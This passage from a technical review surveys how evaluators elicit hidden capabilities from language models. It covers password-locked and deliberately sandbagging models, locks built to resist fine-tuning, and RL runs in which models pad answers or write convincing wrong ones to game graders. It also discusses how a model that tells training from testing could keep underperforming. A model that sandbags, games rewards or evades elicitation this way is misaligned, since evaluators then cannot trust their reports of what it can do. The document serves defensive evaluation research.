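In one small Qwen model, the position along v was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the position about 60% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one, then jumped. Smaller edits barely raise accuracy, which would explain why ordinary steering often fails.

The researchers compared grafting with SFT on eleven locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. Grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on average for each model, and SFT recovered 90% to 103%. Grafting doesn't change the weights, and two to five pairs of recordings were enough to find the direction. But the recordings of good performance came from runs with the password, which an auditor wouldn't have. When the researchers estimated the direction without it, grafting recovered only about 28% of the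 gap. SFT needs correct answers but no password, so it is more practical for an auditor who has never seen the model perform well. Grafting was also less dependable on code, where it recovered at least 92% of the gap in three coding models but 39% in a general-purpose one.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* is less favourable to SFT. Most of its experiments use models prompted to underperform. The paper's own method finds the attention heads (the components that move information between parts of the text) whose connections change most when the model underperforms. It switches these heads off, then trains small adjustments to them on the same demonstrations used for SFT. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, with the standard deviation over five runs for the trained models and for noise injection, which adds random noise to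 the weights.

| Method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 27.3% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 15.6% | 73.0% |
| Noise injection | 33.0% ± 2.8 | 56.5% ± 7.8 |
| SFT on four demonstrations, all weights | 68.1% ± 9.4 | 63.6% ± 19.3 |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads, four demonstrations | 71.4% ± 2.8 | 70.3% ± 1.3 |

Putting examples in the prompt lowered Mistral's performance, while SFT on four demonstrations recovered most of it. For Qwen, examples in the prompt worked better than every kind of training. An evaluator can't know in advance which case applies, so it makes sense to try the prompt first and compare it with SFT. The head adjustments are also a form of supervised training, and restricting them to a few parameters made the results much steadier. But finding the heads requires comparing honest runs with underperforming ones. The test also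 puts ordinary SFT at a disadvantage, since it uses only four demonstrations on multiple-choice questions, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred.

The same paper tested SFT on two password-locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. Average accuracy was only 28% and 18% after SFT on all the weights, and 39% and 21% with LoRA. A much simpler method, writing the first words of the model's reply so that it commits to the correct answer, gave 57% and 50%. The models therefore had the capability and SFT failed to bring it out, although the reference-grafting researchers had found SFT almost completely effective on locks of the same general kind. The choice of demonstrations may explain this, since they came from MMLU, whereas Hofstätter and colleagues had locked these models on questions about hazardous knowledge. If so, this is the same weakness that the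 blue team encountered with Oak.

Noise injection has done poorly on trained locks. In the reference-grafting experiments, it recovered between 0% and 3% of the gap. Taylor and colleagues found that one version raised Cedar's accuracy by up to a quarter on some tests, but it also raised accuracy when the password had already unlocked the model. The method seems better suited to models that are following an instruction to underperform, like the Qwen model in the table.

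### Are locked models too easy to unlock?

Most of these results come from password-locked models, which may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities for other reasons. The experiments partly address this objection.

Locks added by fine-tuning may be shallow and easy to undo with more fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with models of only 18 million parameters, which learned to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task first and were locked afterwards. Others were trained from the start on data in which good answers appeared only with the password, so they had never performed well without it. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same extent. Among the models locked afterwards, those trained on more locking data were also harder to unlock. A small number of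 demonstrations was still enough to unlock every model. The task was very simple, and nobody knows whether the factor of two to four would hold in a large model. If it did, an evaluator with a few hundred demonstrations of long answers would still have far more than enough.

A password may also be an unrealistically simple trigger. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore made a model that solved mathematics problems well in English but badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. It had never seen a good solution in the Spanish format, but a few were enough to restore its performance there. The reference-grafting researchers used RL to train a small Qwen model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. It scored 85% without such a cue and 4% with one. Its internal state had the same simple structure as that of password-locked models, and grafting recovered 99% of the gap. This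 is some evidence that the way a model learns to sandbag doesn't matter much. But when the RL-trained model wrote out its answers instead of choosing a letter, grafting failed in three of four attempts.

Researchers can also make locks that resist elicitation. Circuit breaking trains a model so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, change when the password is absent. The evidence on whether SFT can undo it is mixed. According to Taylor and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues found that fine-tuning could elicit hidden capabilities even though steering failed on circuit-broken models. The reference-grafting researchers built their own circuit-broken model, and no method they tried, including SFT, recovered more than 19% of the gap, although the model still performed well with the password. In the attention-head study, SFT reached 58% on one of the circuit-broken models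 that Hofstätter and colleagues released, twice what it reached on the ordinary locked version of the same model. The details of the fine-tuning therefore probably matter as much as the strength of the lock, so a failed attempt at SFT is weak evidence that a capability is absent, especially if the evaluator tried only one set of demonstrations and one learning rate.

None of these models has goals of its own. A model with the goal of hiding its abilities might perform well on any task it recognised as training, leaving little for the training to correct, and continue to underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. Training on the same kind of task as the test makes this strategy harder, because the model would have to distinguish training from testing. On the other hand, a real sandbagging model might have to work out when and how to underperform,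 perhaps in text that evaluators can read, whereas Cedar and Oak had only acquired a habit. Real sandbagging could therefore be easier to detect, even if the hidden abilities were harder to elicit.

The objection may be strongest for models that aren't sandbagging. Unlike a locked model, one that underperforms because nobody has found the right way to use it may have no ready-made good behaviour to fall back on. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging, and expect that ordinary failures may take many more demonstrations to correct. An evaluator who doesn't know why a score is low shouldn't assume that one demonstration will be enough just because it was for Cedar. It is safer to add demonstrations of each kind of task in the test until the score stops rising, then check whether a different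 demonstrator can raise it further.

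## Eliciting with rewards, alone and after demonstrations

An evaluator who can recognise good work but can't produce it has to train with rewards. RL takes more compute than SFT and needs closer monitoring, and it can fail in two ways. The reward may never rise, or it may rise steadily while the model gets no better at the task.

### The procedure

The evaluator first builds a grader. For capture-the-flag exercises and many programming problems, the grader can be a test that the model can hardly pass without doing the work. For most other tasks, it only approximates what the evaluator wants. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example in which o4-mini names the most likely answer to a medical case. The grader awards up to 85% of the credit for wording similar to a reference answer and 15% for an exact match. It gave 0.82 to "gallstone ileus" because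 the reference was spelled "gall stone ileus", and it gave 0.18 to "amygdala" when the answer was "hippocampus", a different part of the brain. In one run, 16 of 100 answers earned full credit, but the average score was 0.57. Neither figure is the model's accuracy, and RL could raise the average just by teaching the model to use words that are common in the references.

Before training, the evaluator can test the grader on answers whose quality is already known. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) did this in a setting where a program can compute the quality exactly. The model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, and the program worked out which of the request's ten features, such as the user's role, had determined the decision. The researchers generated explanations that ranged from accurate to padded to wrong,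 and measured how often each grader scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half. The rate was 50%, no better than chance, for a grader that checked only whether the decision was right, and 21% for one that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The second grader still made errors because it didn't penalise irrelevant extra features. An evaluator without such a program can run a rougher version of this test on a few dozen answers that experts have ranked, including some that are padded or confidently wrong.

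The evaluator then measures how often the untrained model succeeds, preferably more than once. OpenAI's three runs of o4-mini on the same 100 medical cases averaged 57.2%, 58.6% and 57.0%, so a later gain of a point or two would mean little. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to the company's RL service, warns that RL can't help a model whose score is at either the minimum or the maximum. It also advises against tasks that the model can guess. On a question with four options, random guessing earns a reward a quarter of the time, and RL then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Asking for a written answer instead of a letter makes this less likely. The guide suggests starting with somewhere between several dozen and a few hundred problems. (OpenAI is winding the service down and has closed it to new users, so an outside evaluator who isn't already a customer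 can't use it.)

During training, the evaluator saves checkpoints and plots the average reward. It also helps to read some attempts from each checkpoint, especially high-scoring ones, and look for answers that a careful expert would reject. The evaluator then tests the chosen checkpoint on held-out tasks with a second grader that was not used in training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the information available during training can be insufficient to distinguish correct answers from hacked ones, so the second grader must use new information.

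### When the reward stays flat

If the reward stays at zero, the model isn't finding any successes to learn from. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) creates this situation with a path-finding puzzle. The model sees a list of connections that form a star with ten branches, each ten points long, and has to write out the path from the centre to a given tip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, never solved it, and ordinary RL made no progress in up to 1,000 steps.

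They also tried three methods designed for rare rewards, and all three failed. The first encourages varied attempts in the hope that some succeed. The other two try to reward good intermediate steps, but they judge a step by whether attempts that continue from it reach the right answer. If none do, every step looks equally bad. The researchers ran these two methods about five times longer than the others without success. They then added a helper model that could sometimes finish the puzzle to one of the two methods. The steps now earned rewards, but the model being trained ended up repeating characters or words to fill the space.

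When the researchers added an equal number of easier puzzles, stars with five branches of five points, the same RL algorithm learned to solve the hard puzzle. But the easier puzzles had to require the same skill. When the added stars had only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and give up. When they had very short branches, it learned to look the answer up directly in the list. In both cases the average reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved all of the easy half and none of the hard half. An evaluator who mixes tasks should therefore plot the reward for each kind separately, because the average can look acceptable even if the model scores zero on the tasks that matter.

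Partial credit can also get RL started when a model never earns the full reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs in a notation they had invented, based on a game about sorting robots by coloured patterns. Before RL, the model failed all 128 attempts at each problem, and training with an all-or-nothing reward stagnated. Rewarding the share of tests that a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but the model still almost never wrote a program that passed them all. The researchers then went back to the all-or-nothing reward, starting from the partly trained model. It solved fewer than 1% of the problems for about 450 steps before its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

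Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, so the flat stretch lasted roughly 345,000 attempts. An evaluator who stopped at step 400 would have reported that the training didn't work. But a model that needs this much practice in an unfamiliar notation may well be learning a new skill, so the late success isn't clear evidence that the capability was hidden in the original model.

Training can also stall when every attempt earns the maximum reward. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with the grader that checked only the allow-or-block decision, the reward reached its maximum almost immediately, since the model already got the decision right. The attempts in each group then had equal scores, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Its explanations hadn't improved, although a graph of the reward would look like complete success.

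### When the reward rises and the ability doesn't

Reward hacking is harder to notice than a flat curve because it produces the graph the evaluator hoped for. Most studies can only estimate how much of a gain is real, but Arunkumar and colleagues could measure it because they computed the true score of every attempt alongside the reward. They started with a 4-billion-parameter model whose true score was 0.731 and trained it separately with each of several graders.

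| What the training grader checked | Final score from that grader | Final true score |
|---|---|---|
| The full true score | Same as the true score | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) |
| Whether the cited features were enough to fix the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Whether the explanation included the features that mattered | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Whether the decision was right | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Neither of the two graders that looked at the cited features penalized citing too many, so the model learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, it might cite eight features when only three had determined the decision. The explanations didn't become noticeably wordier, so an evaluator who watched only their length would have missed the change. In ten further runs with varied models and settings, the grader that checked for sufficient features always gave a worse result than the true score, by a clear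 margin in seven. The size of the loss varied too much to predict.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied a more typical kind of grader, a language model that checks answers against a list of criteria. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the grader. A panel of three frontier models from different companies applied the same criteria but was not used in training. According to the panel, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria on the model's medical answers before this training, and gpt-oss-120b about 5%.

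Even an error rate of 10% can be a problem, because training favours answers that exploit the errors. At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
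| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The grader's most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini did best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, yet its training reward was still at or near its peak at the end of the run. With the stronger grader, the model's HealthBench score kept improving.

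Language-model graders don't always cause this much trouble. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried one, and it did no harm, but it only had to identify which features an explanation cited. Ordinary code then calculated the score. Splitting the grading this way may be a useful precaution where the task allows it.

A second grader that uses the same criteria can still miss problems. Even after training with gpt-oss-120b, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges who compared answers without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded answers for including particular points. The independent test should therefore include some judgements of overall quality, or a practical test of whether the answer works.

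Consulting such panels at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper way to tell when to stop training. They had the model answer with the grading criteria in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the criteria. The two probabilities should get closer as the model learns what the criteria require. This measure closely followed the panel's scores in all four main runs, and peaked within 100 training steps of them. It can show that a model has stopped absorbing the criteria, but not whether the criteria are good.

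Greenblatt and colleagues saw a small case of the same problem in their coding experiments. In one variation, they replaced the tests with GPT-3.5's rating of each program from 1 to 5. The ratings made training somewhat faster at first, but the share of correct programs later fell because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

### RL on password-locked models

For their main RL experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues used a stricter reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This left little room for reward hacking on code and mathematics, so the results on those tasks mostly show how well the locked models explored.

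The researchers ran expert iteration for 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 attempts. They ran iterated DPO for 12 rounds, with two attempts at each of about 1,100 problems per round, or roughly 26,400 attempts. Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability to write code and explain bugs. The locked models initially imitated Pythia-1B, which was bad at these tasks but sometimes succeeded.

RL worked less well on mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so poor at competition problems that a model imitating it hardly ever produces a correct solution to reinforce. The researchers also built models that produced random tokens without the password, and RL couldn't recover their abilities at all. In a variation with graded rewards, however, one of these models rose above chance after a single round of DPO, which surprised the researchers. The password would have brought out the ability in every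 case, so the outcome of RL depended on how the model behaved at the start.

Some of the gain in explaining bugs may have come from learning to sound like the reference explanations. Greenblatt and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if a text-comparison model rated it similar enough to a reference, and they used this measure as both the reward and the final test. They chose the cut-off after labelling 50 explanations by hand. The final test for code was better in this respect because it ran the programs.

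RL often reached high accuracy in fewer steps when the locked models first had a short round of SFT on a few answers from Pythia-7B, a larger and somewhat better model. These demonstrations were mediocre, but they helped the models produce enough successes for RL to build on. Greenblatt and colleagues found it best to start RL from an earlier SFT checkpoint than the one they would have chosen by accuracy.

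Locked models may make RL look too effective, in the same way that they do for SFT. Pythia-1B had learned from the strong model's solutions, so even the bad attempts had roughly the right form and were occasionally correct. A model with a naturally hidden capability might never attempt the task in a useful way. Greenblatt and colleagues list this among the main reasons their RL results could be too optimistic.

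### Demonstrations first, then rewards

Those experiments relied on a grader that could tell right answers from wrong ones. When a model is more capable than its evaluators, both the demonstrations and the grading may be poor. Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. A red team trained gpt-oss-120b to sandbag on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and programming contests. A blue team then tried to recover the model's ability, using much weaker models as supervisors.

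The recovery rates below come from *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, The Decoder's news report on the study. According to this report, the sandbagging model gave plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. The blue team's supervisors were GPT-4o-mini and the even weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and the team also had ten answers it knew were correct. The red team knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for that training.

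| Blue team's training | Share of the model's full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| SFT on Llama 3.1 8B's answers | Only 40% on mathematics |
| SFT on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| RL with a weak supervisor as the grader | Almost always a failure; nearly all runs on mathematics gained nothing |
| RL on the ten verified examples | Failure |
| SFT on a weak supervisor's answers, then RL | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1 8B |

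RL alone failed in both of the ways described above. With a weak supervisor as the grader, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers, which raised the reward without improving accuracy. With the ten verified examples, the model presumably had less to exploit, but it kept sandbagging and didn't try the right answers. SFT followed by RL beats SFT alone by a large margin on mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor, but by a small one with GPT-4o-mini. Ten correct answers were nearly as good as the full combination, so an evaluator who can verify a handful of answers should probably do that before setting up RL.

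The combination needs some explaining, because the RL stage uses the same weak grader that the model fooled when it had RL alone. Ryd and colleagues' explanation is that SFT breaks the sandbagging, so that the model makes real attempts and RL can reinforce the good ones. A made-up example shows why this changes what a weak grader teaches. Suppose the grader accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the model gives only wrong answers, then every reward goes to a wrong answer, and training can only teach it which wrong answers are most persuasive. Now suppose that after SFT a third of its answers are correct. The average reward is

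(1/3 × 0.8) + (2/3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.47

A correct answer then scores about 0.33 above the average, and a wrong answer about 0.17 below it. The same grader now pushes the model towards correct answers on average, despite its mistakes. The persuasive wrong answers remain a danger because some score as well as correct ones. The Decoder reports that the method also worked on a model that had already learned to deceive the supervisor, because SFT weakened that habit enough for RL to succeed.

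Research on ordinary reasoning models supports parts of this explanation. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that SFT greatly changes the probabilities of an answer's first tokens, whereas RL changes them only late in training. The opening often determines the approach that follows, so a model that starts its answers badly may keep doing so through a long RL run. Sampling more randomly didn't have the same effect as SFT. The late change in first tokens might also partly explain why RL struggles with a sandbagging model, though nobody seems to have tested this.

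The demonstrations don't have to be correct. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) trained models on solutions with useful reasoning habits before RL. Models trained on wrong solutions with these habits did as well after RL as models trained on correct ones. This fits the finding that SFT on Llama 3.1 8B's answers worked as a first stage, since many of those answers to competition problems must have been wrong.

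Too much SFT can also leave RL with fewer kinds of answers to reinforce, because a model that has learned one way to answer may stop trying others. *POPE* (2026) reports that when SFT preceded RL on hard mathematics problems, the model's attempts became nearly identical, and it solved fewer problems than a model that instead received part of the solution in its prompt during RL. *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites earlier evidence that high accuracy after SFT doesn't guarantee high accuracy after RL.

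Too little SFT is also risky. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), RL hardly worked without SFT because the original model followed the task's instructions poorly. Reward hacking appeared in runs without SFT and in those that started from an early SFT checkpoint. An evaluator can't tell from the accuracy curve how much SFT is best, so it makes sense to start RL from two or three checkpoints. If there is only enough compute for one run, the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts is probably a better basis for choosing the checkpoint than average accuracy, because RL needs occasional successes on as many problems as possible.

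These results depend on the model being unable to tell training from deployment, because a model that can tell them apart could stop sandbagging only during training. Ryd and colleagues tested this by giving their model cues to which one it was in. According to The Decoder, with the weakest supervisor the share of ability recovered fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, RL undid some of the gains from SFT.

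For a capability evaluation, the "deployment" that matters is the final test, so its system prompt, format and surrounding context should match those used in training. An evaluator with a reliable grader can also keep the training scores as a safeguard. If the model solves problems in training but fails similar ones in the test, the training scores are good evidence that it has the capability. They are weaker evidence when the grader is poor, because a high score could then result from reward hacking.

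Relatedly, *Exploration Hacking* (2026) found that models built to under-explore can resist RL elicitation, and that SFT quickly recovered the ability.

The evidence for combining the two methods comes from models trained narrowly to sandbag on short tasks with a single answer. A model could underperform in many more ways over a long programming or research project, such as by reading the wrong data file, and a weak supervisor would find that much harder to notice. Still, the combination worked in all three subjects, even though the red team knew it would be used. It is the best-supported choice for an evaluator who has only mediocre demonstrations and a mediocre grader.

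### What a failed run means

A run that produces no improvement may have been broken. Arunkumar and colleagues report that one standard RL library saved checkpoints identical to the original model, without an error message. Greenblatt and colleagues found that DPO was unpredictably sensitive to the learning rate. An evaluator should therefore check that the weights have changed and run the same code on a case where it ought to succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh did the second check with an easier puzzle, which their model initially solved about 20% of the time. All four of their RL methods learned it, so the failures on the hard puzzle weren't due to faulty code. A password-locked model of similar size would be a better control for capability elicitation, because its hidden ability is known.

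If the code works but the reward stays at zero, training barely changes the weights, so the failed attempts are in effect samples from the original model. After 10,000 failures in a row, that model's average success rate on those problems is probably below 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Someone who used it in the same way, with the same prompt, would almost never see the capability. But a different prompt or a few demonstrations could change this completely, as they did for the locked mathematics models on which RL did poorly.

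If the reward rises and the independent score doesn't, the run provides almost no evidence of what the model can do, because training was pushing it towards something else. The final checkpoint may even be worse than the untrained model, as happened with three of the graders in the access-control experiment. The evaluator should fix the grader and repeat the run. Until then, the evaluator should use the best independently graded score from any checkpoint, including the untrained model, as a lower bound.

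A failure is stronger evidence if the evaluator has ruled out these explanations. This requires that the grader passed an audit, a control run succeeded, and RL started from SFT on more than one set of demonstrations, with some correct answers among the attempts. If the model still doesn't improve, it is reasonable to think that the capability is absent or would take considerably more effort to elicit. This isn't proof, because a model that recognised the training could produce the same result.

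## Whether the training revealed the capability or taught it

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. The gain is 40 points whether the model already had the skill or the fine-tuning taught it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the starting score doesn't help tell these cases apart, because a hidden capability and a missing one can look identical before training. A gain can also come from both. Oak, for instance, gained far more from one demonstration than from its password, and models that weren't sandbagging also gained.

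How much this distinction matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If capability includes what the model could do after any training users could afford, the 60% counts either way. Even then, the distinction affects how hard the capability is to obtain. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden capability, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. If users can only send prompts, the distinction can change the evaluator's conclusion. A revealed skill might appear under an untried prompt, or the model might use it without being asked. If the fine-tuning taught the skill, the 60% measures the evaluator's fine-tuned model and is weak evidence about the one the public will use.

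### Counting repeated attempts

The most direct evidence comes from giving the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If it sometimes produces a sound solution, the training didn't create the ability to solve that problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

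If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. Suppose RL then raises the single-attempt success rate to 80%. The score on a test with one attempt per problem would rise by 78 percentage points, but pass@256 could hardly rise. The model could already solve the problem, and RL may only have made the successful approach its usual one.

The formula applies to single problems and can't be used on a test average. A model that averages 2% might solve every problem 2% of the time, for a pass@256 of 99%, or it might always solve one problem in fifty and never the rest, for a pass@256 of 2%. The evaluator therefore has to estimate pass@k for each problem and then take the average. The standard estimate uses n attempts, of which c are correct, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success:

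pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If n equals k, the estimate for each problem is either 1 or 0, and it can be unreliable when successes are rare. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time will fail all 256 attempts in about 28% of tests.

A low pass@k is much weaker evidence than a high one, because it covers only one prompt and one way of sampling. For example, the locked models that wrote random tokens without the password would fail every attempt at a programming problem.

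### Does RL add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), meaning rewards that a program can check, does more than concentrate existing abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The models included Qwen2.5 at 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and each had up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem.

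In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They then tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems.

| Model | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
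| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On MATH-500, RL more than doubled the single-attempt score, although the base model could already solve nearly every problem within 256 attempts. The fall in Omni-MATH pass@256 suggests that longer training eliminated some rare solutions. Five other RL algorithms gave similar results.

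Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve. On the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of coding problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore had the base model answer the AIME problems without showing its working, and removed the 12 it occasionally got right that way. They then read its solutions to the hardest remaining problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. Five of six had at least one valid solution, leaving out one ambiguous case.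 On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 24 of 25 did.

These checks are small and require judgement. For example, one solution that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes in its final working, each of 100, that cancel out, but its method is sound, so it isn't a guess. The coding results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and they followed the same pattern as the mathematics results. Guessing therefore probably explains some of the high pass@k scores, but not the overall result.

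A falling pass@256 doesn't prove that RL taught nothing, however. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard RL trains mostly on problems where pass@256 can hardly improve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already close to 100%. Training on that problem can still make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

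The losses could hide real gains. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although a larger number of solvable ones were eventually lost. Some of this movement must be chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and a 23% chance of solving it in a second set of 256 without any training. A second experiment gives better evidence. When the researchers trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. (GRPO would learn nothing from such groups, but a method that penalises every wrong answer can still learn what to avoid.)

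Adding a few demonstrations made a larger difference in Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary RL lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the researchers' method raised it by 9.8. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it couldn't solve in 256. They trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to these twenty problems before continuing with RL. About sixty solutions can't contain much mathematics. The researchers also asked the teacher to include self-checks and alternative approaches, so the model may have learned better habits for using what it already knew. If so, the base model was more capable than its pass@256 suggested.

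*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits parts of both positions. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements in each step multiply. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem 12% of the time. RL hasn't added a new kind of step, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Whether to call that teaching is partly a matter of definition. Either way, repeated attempts alone would hardly ever have produced the solution from the untuned model, which is what matters for assessing that model's risk.

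The evidence that RL can teach new capabilities comes mostly from longer training and unfamiliar tasks. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes researchers who think RL can find new solutions if the tasks are novel and the training is long enough. The model that eventually learned an invented programming notation may be an example. The survey concludes that RL mainly sharpens what the base model can already do, but may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its competence.

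An evaluator's RL run is usually short and its tasks are rarely entirely new, so most of the uplift on problems the base model sometimes solved probably reflects existing ability. Uplift on problems it never solved is ambiguous, because a better prompt might have produced the same uplift.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

Some RL gains can't come from information in the reward, because the reward contains none. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

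| What earned the reward | Change in MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | +27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin toss | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 points |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have contained whatever produced the 21.4-point gain. The effect depended strongly on the model, as Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards.

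Shao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its working, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of these were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with any of the meaningless rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 90% or more. The researchers also brought out the habit without training by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, which raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the Llama models' scores by more than 20 points because they had no such skill.

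It is less clear why random rewards should encourage a useful habit, since the pushes towards and away from any answer ought to cancel on average. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a limit in GRPO on how far one update can change the probability of a token. Clipping makes the pushes uneven, favouring what the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such studies, critics have also calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains and have found similar gains in models outside the Qwen family.

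Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when models were given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to write the rest, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might therefore partly be bringing out remembered answers. Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems are consistent with this. A coin-toss reward added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

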